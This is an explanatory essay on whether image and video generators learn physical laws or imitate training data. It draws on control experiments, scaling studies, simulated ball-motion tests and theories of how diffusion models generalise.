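When a generator produces the clip a user requested, this shows that the model connects requests with outputs. Whether this is also evidence of a learned mechanism depends on how the user steered the model. Users can describe the output they want, change the latent variables from which the model builds it, or alter the network itself, and the model must have learned different things to respond well to each.

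### Three ways to control a generator

The most common method is conditioning on text or labels, in which the network receives a description along with its noise. To succeed, the model must have learned which outputs go with which descriptions. The copier from the falling-ball example meets this requirement, since it returns a 2 m clip when asked for 2 m.

A user can also move along a latent direction. Many image generators build a picture $G(z)$ from a list of random numbers $z$. Adding a fixed list $w$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, gives $G(z+\alpha w)$, and for some choices of $w$ the face grows older as $\alpha$ increases. If the same $w$ works on nearly every face, age must vary along one direction in the model's latent space. This is evidence of how the model is organised, particularly when nobody labelled the training photographs by age. But this kind of organisation doesn't require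 a law either, since a library of clips sorted by height has a perfect direction for height.

The third method is to edit units or weights. A unit computes one number, or one map of numbers, from the layer before it, and a weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. This method works only if the network contains a part that affects the chosen property and little else. The toy models' outputs look alike for every prompt between 1 and 5 m, but the models differ sharply in how they can be edited. To make the law of fall describe the Moon, we change $g$ from 9.81 to 1.62. In the power curve, we change the constant $a$ from 0.452 to 1.111, which also gives the correct time from every height. The parabola has three coefficients, and all three have to grow by a factor of 2.46. Changing only one gives a curve that fits no planet. In the copier, we would have to replace every clip.

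The edit to the power curve works only because someone who knows the law calculated 1.111. So a successful edit can show that a network is easy to adapt, even when the knowledge behind the edit came from the person who made it.

### When the prompt supplies the answer

Suppose a user types "an apple falls from a branch" and gets a convincing clip of a falling apple. The prompt already stated the outcome, so the model had to know what falling apples look like but didn't have to work out that an unsupported apple falls. A model that had learned the mechanism and one that relied on a shortcut would both almost certainly succeed. If their probabilities of success were, for illustration, 0.98 and 0.95, a success would multiply the odds that the model has learned the mechanism by only about 1.03.

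A better prompt describes the cause and leaves out the effect, for example "scissors cut the stem of an apple". The improvement is limited because clips of cut stems usually show falling fruit, so a model can produce the fall from that association alone. A tester can learn more by asking for something that captions rarely mention. If the prompt has the apple fall from the top of a 20 m tower, the tester can count the frames until it lands. At 24 frames a second, the fall should take about 48 frames, a number that isn't given in the prompt.

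The answer can also come from a second model. OpenAI's Sora report describes a language model that expands short prompts into detailed captions before the video model receives them. If a user writes "someone lets go of a glass" and the language model adds that it shatters on the floor, the language model has predicted the outcome and the video model only had to depict it. Outside testers who can't read the expanded caption can't tell which model predicted the shattering.

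Changing latent variables or units avoids this problem because it involves no words. Researchers developed most of these methods on older image generators, but they still show what a test without prompts can establish.

### Early experiments on image generators

Much of this work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images from random numbers and another is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs.

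Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, looked for units that correspond to objects. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, describes the two phases of their method. First, the researchers mark the region of a generated image that shows, say, a tree, and look for units whose activity maps match that region. Because a match shows only a correlation, they then generate the image with the candidate units forced off and again with them forced on, and compare how much tree appears. The average difference over many images and locations is the units' causal effect on trees.

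Switching on the units for doors added a door only where one fits, such as on the wall of a building. Later layers combine the units' signal with the surroundings, so the units do not simply paste in a picture of a door. The restriction on where doors appear does not show that the network has learned how buildings work, since a painter who understands buildings can still paint a door in the sky. The training photographs show doors in walls and none in the sky, so good observational fit would produce the same restriction.

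Ali Jahanian and colleagues tested how far a GAN's outputs can be steered in a 2019 study. They edited generated images with ordinary operations such as zooming, searched for a latent direction $w$ that reproduced the edit, and then moved further along it. Moderate changes worked, but the achievable range depended on how much the training photographs varied. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, cite this study as evidence that such generators inherit the biases of their datasets and do not fully capture the regularities of natural images. That seems right, because rotation works the same way at 100 degrees as at 10, so a generator that represented orientation as a separate variable should not be limited to the angles in its training photographs.

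Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, tried exchanging parts between images. They generated two images from independent random inputs and stored the activity of one intermediate layer for each. They then replaced a chosen group of channels in the first image's stored activity with the same channels from the second, and ran the rest of the network on the result to produce a hybrid image. If the group is a module, the hybrid should combine one aspect of the second image with everything else from the first.

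To find such groups without labels, they measured which parts of the image each channel affected. They repeatedly replaced a channel's activity with values from other images and averaged the absolute change at every pixel to get an influence map. Channels with similar maps formed a candidate module. The modules allowed targeted edits. In BigGAN, a large generator trained on everyday photographs, some edits placed an object on a background it had not previously appeared with.

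Besserve and colleagues call such an intervention faithful if the original model could have produced the resulting image. This criterion compares the result only with what the model can already produce, so a faithful edit may still show something that cannot happen. An unfaithful edit may produce either a visual artefact or a correct extrapolation to something new.

Leeb's group measured how latent variables affect one another. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, worked with variational autoencoders, which have an encoder that turns images back into latent variables. They draw a latent list $z$, replace its $j$-th entry with a fresh random value to get $z'$, generate both images, and encode both again. If $h(z)$ is the result of generating and re-encoding, the response of variable $k$ to a change in variable $j$ is

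$$M_{jk}=\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(h_k(z')-h_k(z))^2\big]}.$$

A diagonal entry $M_{jj}$ near 0 means changing variable $j$ has no effect the encoder can detect, and one near 1 means the encoder recovers the new value almost exactly. Off-diagonal entries show side effects on other variables.

In one model with 24 latent variables, trained on synthetic scenes containing a single object, interventions showed that variable 20 controlled the object's size. Changing variable 20 also changed variable 4, which affected the object's shape, but changing variable 4 left variable 20 alone. A standard measure of disentanglement had linked variable 4 to size because the two were correlated. A user who relied on that link to resize the object would have changed its shape instead.

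The method uses the model's own encoder to measure the results, so it misses any change that the encoder doesn't detect. It also tests only the generator, so it can't show whether size affects shape in the process that made the scenes. In this dataset, the designers varied size and shape independently, so the side effect is an error that the model learned.

Bose, Monti and Grover (2022), in *Controllable Generative Modeling via Causal Reasoning*, built their method, CAGE, around this distinction. CAGE trains a classifier on the latent variables for each of two attributes, such as gender and blond hair. It then generates many faces, moves each face's latent variables across the gender classifier's boundary, and measures how the blond hair classifier's output changes. It repeats the procedure with the attributes swapped and compares the two effects to estimate which attribute is the cause.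 Komanduri and colleagues contrast this with CausalGAN, whose designers have to assume the causal relations in advance.

In a GAN trained on faces, CAGE inferred that gender affects hair colour. Using the inferred causal directions to choose which attribute to edit, or which image to start from, improved results over standard methods by an average of 66.7 and 83.3 percent in human evaluations. Bose and colleagues warn that a generator's causal structure can differ arbitrarily from that of its data. For example, training could produce a face generator in which blond hair causes femininity.

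CAGE's arrows may not reflect cause and effect even within the generator. In the version with linear classifiers, a step of length $\alpha$ perpendicular to one boundary changes the distance to the other by $\alpha\,h_1\!\cdot h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are unit vectors perpendicular to the two boundaries. The change is the same whichever boundary the step crosses. Any asymmetry must therefore come from the step lengths, how steeply each classifier's probability rises, or where the faces lie, and none of these clearly reflects cause and effect.

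### How much of the output range a user can reach

An edit that works on some images doesn't show that users can control a property in general. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, January 2026), a study led by researchers at Apple, estimates what share of the possible outputs a user can obtain at all.

Cheng and colleagues treat a conversation with a generator as a control process, the kind of system engineers analyse when designing a thermostat. The conversation starts from an opening text $x_0$. At each turn the user supplies an input, the generator produces a text or image, and a measuring function turns that output into a value $y$, such as the number of cars in the image. The reachable set contains every value that some sequence of inputs can produce from a given opening. The controllable set contains the values that users can reach from every opening or, in the relaxed version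 used in the experiments, from at least 90 percent of them. For continuous quantities, they divide the range into $N$ bins and allow a margin of error.

Nobody can try every input, so they estimate these sets by sampling. An outcome that occurs with probability at least $p$ stays absent from $m$ independent tries with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing any of $N$ such outcomes is therefore at most $N(1-p)^m$. Keeping this below a chosen $\delta$ requires

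$$m\ge\frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)},$$

and the theorem also requires $m$ to be at least $N$. With 10 bins and both $p$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, 104 tries are enough.

They repeat this for $k$ random openings and keep only the outcomes that appear every time. With 57 openings, an outcome reachable from fewer than 90 percent of openings has a probability below 0.0025 of being kept. But the error risks from each opening add up, so if each reachable set came with only 95 percent confidence, the overall confidence across 57 openings would fall to about 5 percent. Increasing the tries per opening from 104 to 194 raises it to about 92 percent.

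The guarantee assumes nothing about the model's internals, so it can be used on any generator. But it holds only for the chosen distribution of inputs, openings and measuring function. The sampled requests rarely produce outcomes outside the estimated set, although a cleverer prompt might.

The experiments used easy tasks. Three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than leading chatbots, had to write text with a requested level of formality, which a separate network scored from 0 to 1. If a text missed the target, the user reported both the requested and the measured score and asked again. None of the three models was fully controllable within five turns without examples in the prompt, but two were when the prompt contained five examples. Even with examples, the models often overshot after feedback and did not settle on the target. The table gives the share of possible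 outcomes in the estimated controllable set when the prompt contained five examples.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | incomplete | 100% | 100% |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Even or odd number | incomplete | 100% | incomplete |

Qwen3-4B thus had complete control of formality but almost none of word length, where it tended to write stock sentences about a cat on a mat or a quick brown fox. Larger versions of Qwen did better on formality when given no examples, but the 14-billion-parameter version still missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

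Image generators had trouble too. Cheng and colleagues asked them for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, using 80 kinds of object. The best model, FLUX-s, usually drew more objects when asked for more, with rank correlations above 0.9, but its median error was about 3.5 objects. When asked to put one object in a corner, the models tended to put it in the centre.

These results weaken the premise that generators are controllable, at least for small models and ordinary prompts. They also show that successful control can be weak evidence that a model has learned the underlying mechanism. In the trials that Cheng and colleagues examined by hand, Qwen3-4B picked the example in the prompt closest to the requested formality score and changed a word or two. When asked for 25.65 percent formality, it took the 25 percent example, "Wow I'm so tired", and added a remark about the weather.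 The model received a perfect score for controllability by generalizing from the cases in its prompt.

A generator can also reach every value without following requests. The main text of *GenCtrl* calls image saturation uncontrollable, but the appendix reports that FLUX-s and another generator, SDXL, reached the whole range. The correlation between requested and produced saturation was below 0.1, which explains the discrepancy. A generator that ignored its prompt and chose a saturation at random would also cover the whole range. Coverage therefore counts as useful control only with calibration, meaning that the output tracks the request.

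### Identical pictures from different networks

The best case for using control as a diagnostic comes from Kumar and colleagues, who compared two networks with the same outputs. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its coordinates. Visitors chose parents from 15 pictures at a time, and a program mutated the parents' networks to produce the next generation. One lineage eventually produced a picture of a skull.

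Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers, gave a copy random weights, and trained the copy with stochastic gradient descent to reproduce the picture. The two skulls look identical. Since the coordinates are each network's only input, the picture shows its output for every possible input, so no test of outputs could tell the two networks apart.

Varying a single weight in the bred network opened the mouth or made one eye wink, but the picture remained a skull. In the trained network, the same kind of edit distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. The hidden units are consistent with this difference. Left-right symmetry appears early in the bred network and persists, with separate units for features such as the eyes and mouth, whereas in the trained network symmetry emerges only at the output.

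Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what should be one concept, here the two halves of a face, and entangled because parts that should be independent interfere with one another. They chose the published examples to show both networks at their best while staying representative, and released all the others. They also changed many weights at once in random directions and found the same contrast between the networks. This makes it unlikely that the trained network contains the other network's tidy features in a rotated form, which changing single weights would not reveal.

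The comparison inherently favors the bred network, however. Picbreeder's visitors selected among mutated networks for many generations, so lineages whose mutations produced coherent pictures were more likely to continue. Varying a weight therefore tests almost exactly what the visitors had selected for. The trained network was trained on only one skull, which contains no information about how skulls vary. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might unify the representation, and leave that experiment to others.

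Coherent variation doesn't show that a model has learned the correct mechanism either. An image of a skull can be made to wink in an orderly way, even though skulls have no eyelids. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a follow-up from November, adds that the same training data nearly always allow several equally plausible unified representations, much as one would expect from the identifiability theorems. It also proposes, as a testable consequence, that further training should nearly always damage what a fractured network has already learned, because only highly coordinated changes to many of its weights produce a coherent result.

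The evidence for large generators is thinner. Kumar and colleagues asked the image generator in GPT-4o, as released in March 2025, for an image of a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb, and it succeeded every time. When they changed "man" to "ape", it failed every time, in different ways. They suggest that the model has separate procedures for human and ape hands and no general one for adding a thumb. This is plausible, but a model with a general procedure could also fail if the word "ape" interfered with it. Telling these explanations apart requires bypassing the prompt.

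### Abilities that prompts miss

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained a small diffusion model on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested whether it could produce small blue ones, a combination absent from the training data. They specified colour and size with numbers rather than words.

Early in training, the model produced something close to a training class when given the new request, as the copier would. With ordinary requests, some of the five training runs reliably produced small blue circles after about 8,000 steps, while others never did. Park and colleagues then tried two other methods on the same runs. One added or subtracted the network's internal component for a concept, such as blue. The other exaggerated the request, for example by specifying a stronger blue than any in the data. Both methods worked in all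 five runs from about 6,000 steps.

Neither method worked before about 6,000 training steps, which is hard to explain if the methods themselves put the answer into the model. Park and colleagues also took the part of the network that processes requests, as it was at the end of a successful run, and inserted it into earlier versions of the same model. Ordinary requests then began to work at about the same point in training as the other two methods. The model could apparently combine size and colour before it had learned to do so in response to ordinary requests.

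A model trained on photographs of celebrities showed a similar gap. After 2 million training steps, it still did not generate women with hats when prompted to, a combination missing from its training data. Interventions inside the network produced such images as early as about 500,000 steps.

Incomplete captions make the gap worse. Park and colleagues describe a leading image generator that drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one, presumably because captions rarely mention a strawberry's usual colour. They reproduced the effect by removing the word "red" from some captions of red triangles. As they removed it from more captions, the model's output for "blue triangle" turned purple and finally red. When the word was missing from half of the captions, plain requests still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 training steps, while exaggerated requests succeeded after about 1,000.

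A failed prompt is therefore weaker evidence against a mechanism than it seems. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a failure divided the odds by 8 because a model with the mechanism would fail only 5 percent of the time. If prompts miss existing abilities often enough to raise that rate to 20 percent, the same failure divides the odds by only 2. However, the abilities in these experiments are modest. Combining a known size with a known colour is much easier than computing how an object moves, and Park and colleagues note that their concepts are simple and their data mostly synthetic.

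### Three checks on a control result

A tester should increase the requested change until the output stops following it, and compare that point with the limits of the training data. If control ends where the data end, as it did for zooming in the steerability study, imitation is enough to explain it. The tester also has to plot output against request, because *GenCtrl* found outputs that covered the full range of saturation but had almost no relation to the saturation requested. Control well beyond the data is much better evidence of a learned mechanism, but it is not conclusive, since the power curve in the toy example extrapolates perfectly in height without a separate variable for gravity.

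Changing one property of an output should leave unrelated properties unchanged. A generator fails this test if it changes an object's shape along with its size, or if it can add a thumb to a man but not to an ape. The tester has to decide in advance which properties are unrelated. *Structural Disentanglement of Causal and Correlated Concepts* (2024) separates factors that cause one another from factors that merely occur together, and argues that reliable control requires representing both kinds of relation. For example, hair colour and gender are correlated in celebrity photographs, but changing someone's hair colour should not change their face.

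A generator should also get **downstream consequences** right: when one property causes another, changing the first should change the second in the right direction and by the right amount. In the lamp example, a generator that brightens the lamp but leaves the floor dark does very well on independence but gets the physics wrong. A generator that brightens the lamp when someone lights the floor with a spotlight also fails, because light on the floor doesn't turn up the lamp. None of the image studies described here compared the size of such an effect with a real-world measurement. The measurement is easy for a lamp, but for a glass hitting a tiled floor, someone has to drop glasses and record what happens.

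## Scaling experiments: what improvement with size and data shows

Developers usually measure scalability by a model's loss, its average prediction error on data of the same kind as the training data. For a language model, the loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

### What a scaling law measures

A scaling law is a curve fitted to the losses of many models of different sizes. The usual form is a power law,

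$$L(n)=L_\infty+a\,n^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the amount of one resource, such as training examples, and $L_\infty$ is the error that remains because the data are partly random. On logarithmic axes, the part above $L_\infty$ is a straight line with slope $-b$. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare model size, data and training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction: the loss keeps falling if developers increase all of them together, but too little of one limits the gain. These trends hold over several orders of magnitude, and researchers have found similar ones for images and video.

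The copier from the falling-ball example also follows a scaling law. With ten times as many clips, its largest error falls to a tenth, so $b=1$. If the clips vary in $D$ independent properties, such as height, ball size and starting speed, and $n$ clips are spaced on a grid, the gaps between neighbours are proportional to $n^{-1/D}$, so $b=1/D$.

A model that already has the formula for the law of fall, and only has to estimate $g$ from noisy clips, has an error that shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$. The error of a copier with $D=2$ shrinks at the same rate, so the two would be parallel lines on a scaling plot, but only the model with the formula would also predict a 20 m drop correctly.

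How fast the error falls does give some evidence of whether a model is copying. With $D=10$, a copier needs ten billion times as many clips to cut its error to a tenth, so a model that improves quickly on such varied data is not copying whole examples. It may still be copying parts of them, since a part varies in fewer ways than the whole.

### Smooth loss and abrupt abilities

Smooth improvement in average performance can hide sudden changes on particular tasks. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) got three-digit additions right less than 1 percent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version managed 8 percent and the 175-billion-parameter version 80 percent. They compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are much easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. They also wrote that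 it was unclear when or why such jumps happen.

A jump in accuracy can come from the scoring method rather than from a model discovering the rule. An addition counts as correct only if every digit is right, so a model that gets each digit right with independent probability $p$ gets a four-digit sum right with probability $p^4$. Scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent then correspond to values of $p$ of about 32, 53 and 95 percent, which is a fairly steady improvement. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in 2023 and found that many reported jumps become gradual improvements when the score gives partial credit.

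Particular abilities can also get worse as models grow. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) compared small, medium and large versions of networks trained to solve the differential equations of physics, in 40 pairings of architecture and equation. The large version was best in 23 pairings, but only 18 improved with each increase in size, and a quarter of the results from medium and large versions were worse than the small version's. Although these networks don't generate video, the results show that a developer can't infer progress on one physical law from progress on average.

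### Balls in a simulator

To test whether a model learns a law through scaling, an experimenter has to know the law, control what the model sees in training, and measure its errors outside the training range. Bingyi Kang, Yang Yue and colleagues did all three in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated clips, because a generator trained on internet video might already have seen the test situations.

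The clips came from Box2D, a two-dimensional physics engine, and covered three scenarios:

- A ball moves horizontally at constant speed (inertia).
- Two balls collide without losing energy (conservation of energy and momentum).
- A ball with some horizontal speed falls under constant gravity (a parabola).

Each clip had 32 frames at 128 × 128 pixels and covered 3.2 seconds of simulated time. In training, the balls had radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4, in the simulator's units. Tests outside these ranges used radii of 0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2.0, speeds of 0 to 0.8 or 4.5 to 6.0, or both. The models had 22.5, 89.5 or 310 million parameters and trained on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million clips. They had to generate the rest of each clip from its first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed.

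To score a generated clip, a program located each ball by its colour, computed its velocity from the change in position between frames, and compared this with the simulator:

$$e=\frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\left|v_t^i-\hat v_t^i\right|.$$

$N$ is the number of balls, $T$ the set of frames in which they are fully visible, $v$ the measured velocity and $\hat v$ the true one. Clips from the simulator itself score about 0.010 on uniform motion because the measurement is slightly imprecise, so no model can be expected to do better.

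Inside the training range, scaling reduced the error on uniform motion from 0.022 for the smallest model with the least data to 0.012 for the largest with the most. Outside the range, the same large model had an error of 0.427, about 35 times as high. More data did not reliably reduce the error there. As its training set grew, the 89.5-million-parameter model's error went from 0.433 to 0.328 and then to 0.358. Kang and colleagues also trained a 456-million-parameter model on 3 million clips of uniform motion and saw no improvement outside the range. Giving the collision models the balls' state as numbers raised the error outside the range slightly, and giving it as text raised the error considerably.

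The failure on uniform motion is the most informative because it involves a very simple law, under which the ball keeps the speed it has in the first three frames. The compression step doesn't explain the failure, since compressing and decompressing clips without generating anything gave a score of 0.0105.

Still, the generated balls seem to have partly followed the unfamiliar speeds. Suppose a model replaced every unfamiliar speed with the nearest one from training and made no other mistakes. Its average error would be roughly 0.7 if the tests were spread evenly over the unfamiliar speeds and a third of them changed only the radius. The measured error was lower, at 0.427.

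### New combinations of familiar objects

Users ask a video generator for familiar things in an unfamiliar arrangement more often than for a single quantity far outside its usual range. To test this case, Kang and colleagues used PHYRE, a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which gives 70 possible combinations, or templates. They held back ten templates for testing and trained on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 clips per template. Ten people then judged the generated clips on first impression, marking as abnormal any that broke physical laws.

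| Parameters | Templates in training | FVD, new templates | Abnormal, trained templates | Abnormal, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 22.1 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 19.7 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 18.7 | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 21.4 | 3% | 24% |

More templates and a larger model both clearly helped here. The table also shows that the Fréchet Video Distance is a poor measure of physical accuracy. The smaller model with 60 templates and the larger one with 6 have almost the same distance, 21.4 and 22.1, but the raters found 24 percent of the smaller model's clips abnormal and 67 percent of the larger model's.

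The models could have improved without learning mechanics. Each test template differs from 16 others by only one object. At most nine of those could also have been held back, so the 60-template training set contained at least seven of them. Even the six-template set showed every pair of object types together. A model could therefore do well by combining two-object interactions from its training data, and Kang and colleagues found that their models can do this in simpler scenes. One model was trained on clips of two balls colliding and separate clips of a ball bouncing off a wall. When the collision took place near the wall, the model generated the collision and then the bounce. But when the training clips of bounces never included a red ball, the red ball sometimes vanished after the collision.

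Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations, not just the volume of data. Their experiment cannot separate the two, because using ten times as many templates also meant using ten times as many clips. Zhao, Ren and colleagues varied them separately in an earlier paper, *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* (2018). They trained GANs and variational autoencoders on images of a disk with 5 sizes, 9 horizontal and 9 vertical positions, and 5 proportions of red, about 2,000 combinations in all. When the training images contained only 10 or 20 of these combinations, the models reproduced them almost exactly. With about 100, the models also generated many new ones. Halving or doubling the number of images made no difference, nor did increasing the network from 3 million to 24 million parameters.

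However, new combinations aren't always desirable. In another of their datasets, Zhao and colleagues let one pair of shapes appear in only a quarter of the colour combinations. The model generated the pair only in those colours when the dataset had 16 combinations of shape and colour, but also generated it in others when there were 81. Whether it produced the missing colours depended on how varied the rest of the data were, whereas someone who knew how the images were made would know whether those colours were impossible or just absent from the sample.

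The models also broke rules that held in every training image. After training on hundreds of thousands of pictures, all with exactly six dots, they generated pictures with four to nine dots. A person would notice the six-dot rule within a few examples.

### Evidence for case-based generalization

A high error outside the training range shows that a model has not learned the general law, but it doesn't show what the model does instead. To find out, Kang and colleagues designed training sets for which a model that imitates its training examples would produce different results from one that follows the law.

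One experiment left out the middle speeds. The training clips showed balls moving at speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, and the test clips started at speeds in between. The generated balls tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the trained ranges, violating the law of inertia. When the researchers narrowed the gap, or filled in part of it without increasing the total number of clips, the model handled most of the missing speeds correctly. In collisions, errors were similarly low for unseen pairs of speeds between trained ones, but large for pairs beyond them. Any smooth curve fitted to the data would behave this way, so success between training examples is weak evidence that the model has learned the law.

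Another experiment tested whether irrelevant examples could mislead the model. One training set contained only balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4. The other also contained their mirror images, so half the motion went left. The researchers then tested both models on balls that started out moving right at 1 to 2.5. Both models made the balls too fast. The model trained with mirror images also occasionally made a ball turn around after the third frame and go left, so adding correct examples of motion had produced a new violation of the law.

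Kang and colleagues suggest that the model matched the ball to the leftward clips as the closest examples. But a ball moving right at 1 differs in velocity by 1.5 from a training ball moving right at 2.5, and by 3.5 from one moving left at 2.5. A model that copied the clip with the closest velocity would not turn the ball around. The experiment is strong evidence against a learned law of inertia, but weaker evidence that the model retrieves the nearest example, unless the network measures similarity in some other way.

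To find out what counts as similar, they set pairs of properties against each other. For example, they trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it the start of a clip with a blue ball. Right after the given frames, the blue ball turned into a blue square, and a red square turned into a red ball. This happened in all 1,400 test cases, so colour took precedence over shape. When they set colour against size, the size changed and the colour stayed fixed in all 202 cases. Comparing the other pairs gave the order

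$$\text{colour}>\text{size}>\text{velocity}>\text{shape}.$$

Some preferences in this order are stronger than others. The model kept both size and velocity for most new combinations, with a slight preference for size at the extremes. But a ball's colour strongly affected its speed. After training on slow red balls and fast blue ones, the model made slow blue balls much too fast. In a control experiment with only red balls, the predictions stayed accurate, so the error came from the conflict between properties. The order also stayed the same when the researchers replaced the network that compresses the video with one from CogVideo, an openly available generator.

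They trace the order to how many pixels each property affects. Changing a ball's colour alters almost every pixel on its surface, while turning it into a square alters only the corners. The model is trained to reduce errors in compressed images, and a wrong colour adds more to that error than a wrong shape. They tested this with a blue ball and a red ring, where a change of shape affects many pixels. Colour no longer always took priority, and a red ring could become either a red ball or a blue ring. This supports the explanation and means that the order depends on the objects. The order has no basis in mechanics, since a ball's colour doesn't influence its motion.

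### New images without a global rule

Turning a blue ball into a blue square produces a new combination of features copied from the training data. Research on image generators explains in more detail how a network can produce new images without copying whole examples or learning a rule for the whole scene.

If a diffusion network reduced its training error to the minimum, its estimate of the clean image behind a noisy image $y$ would be a weighted average of the training images $x_i$,

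$$\hat x(y)=\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-\lVert y-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert y-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. As generation proceeds and $\sigma$ shrinks, the weight of the nearest training image approaches 1 and the output becomes a copy. The lowest possible training loss therefore belongs to a copier. Everything original that a diffusion model produces depends on its network not reaching that minimum.

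Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, showed how the amount of training data affects whether a diffusion model copies its training images. They split a collection of celebrity faces into two sets with no images in common, trained one network on each, and started both from the same noise. With up to 100 images per set, each network reproduced its own training images. With 100,000, the two networks generated almost the same face, which resembled nothing in either set.

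Such networks have learned something that both sets share, but they can agree and still both be wrong. Two people who fitted parabolas to separate sets of falling-ball clips would get nearly the same curve, and both would be wrong at 20 m. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalization as independence from the particular training sample, and they note that this doesn't establish whether the learned distribution is accurate.

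One test of accuracy used images of a single disk, in which only five quantities varied: two for position, one for size and two for brightness. When the noise is weak, an ideal network would keep only the differences that come from these five quantities. The trained network kept them, but it also kept wave-like patterns along the edge of the disk and across the background, and it fell further short of the ideal as the noise got weaker. Even with 100,000 examples, it had not reduced the images to the five variables. On another family of synthetic images, made of smooth regions with smooth borders, the same wave patterns are close to optimal and the network did nearly as well as theory allows, so its built-in biases suited that process better than the disks.

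Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out what such preferences can produce. In a convolutional network, each output pixel depends on a limited neighbourhood of input pixels, and the network applies the same operation everywhere in the image. Kamb and Ganguli calculated the best possible denoiser under these two restrictions. It is a weighted average like the one above, except that it compares each pixel's neighbourhood with patches of the training images instead of comparing whole images. Different parts of a new picture can therefore be copies of patches from different training images.

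The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A network without the restrictions could generate only these two. With neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 pixels, the theory allows any picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 block centred on it. Broad stripes qualify, as do an enormous number of other patterns that look nothing like the training data.

The theory predicts individual images. Kamb and Ganguli measured how large the trained networks' neighbourhoods were at each stage of generation, then gave the networks and their formula the same starting noise. On four sets of small images, the predictions typically explained 89 to 96 percent of the variation in the networks' outputs. The theory also reproduced trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. Late in generation, each neighbourhood is less than about five pixels wide, so one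 part of the picture develops into a leg without information about how many legs are elsewhere.

The number of legs is a simple global constraint, and these networks generate convincing fabric without satisfying it. Copying patches would also help explain how the loss can fall quickly on images that vary in thousands of ways. A small patch varies in far fewer ways than a whole image, so the $D$ in the copier's scaling law is much smaller. Patch copying may explain the identical faces too, since two sets of 100,000 faces contain nearly the same patches.

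Unlike these networks, video generators use attention, which lets every part of a clip influence every other part. The ball models in Kang and colleagues' experiments also used it. For an image generator with attention, Kamb and Ganguli's theory typically explained only 77 percent of the variation, compared with 48 percent for a formula that copies whole images. The generator often produced a coherent object where the theory predicted a patchwork. So attention adds some global structure, but the theory does not describe what kind.

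*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) argues that researchers now largely know why big diffusion models don't memorize. The training time at which copying begins grows in proportion to the number of images, and developers stop long before then. The paper argues that the open question is what the networks learn before copying begins. In its experiments on small photographs, larger networks started copying sooner but reached better image quality before they did. The usual distance measures gave nearly the same results whether generated images were compared with training images or unseen ones, even as a model went from producing new pictures to producing copies. A scaling curve for image quality can therefore miss this change.

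### Larger models and richer data

The obvious objection to the ball experiments is that the models were small and were trained only on coloured shapes. The largest Cosmos 3 video model has 64 billion parameters, about 140 times as many as the largest model in those experiments.

The more serious part of the objection is that the data are too limited. Clips of balls at speeds between 1 and 4 do not rule out a world in which faster balls slow down to 4. A person dismisses that world because of everything else they have seen move. A network trained from scratch has only these clips to learn from, so its failure shows only that its inductive biases do not favour the simple law. A network trained on millions of varied videos might still succeed, since one law that covers all of them might be easier to learn than a separate pattern for each.

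Kang and colleagues tried to answer this by taking Stable Video Diffusion, which was already trained on internet video, and training it further on uniform motion. Its error was 0.051 for speeds inside the training range and 0.908 for speeds outside it, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for their own 89.5-million-parameter model. Pretraining on real video had not helped, but the pretrained model did worse even inside the range, which they attribute to the large difference between internet video and their plain test clips. The further training, 300,000 steps on a narrow range of speeds, may also have overwritten whatever general knowledge of motion the model had. On their project page, they nevertheless say that video generation fails to learn physical laws "even with scaling". The paper's more careful conclusion, that scaling alone is not enough, fits the evidence better.

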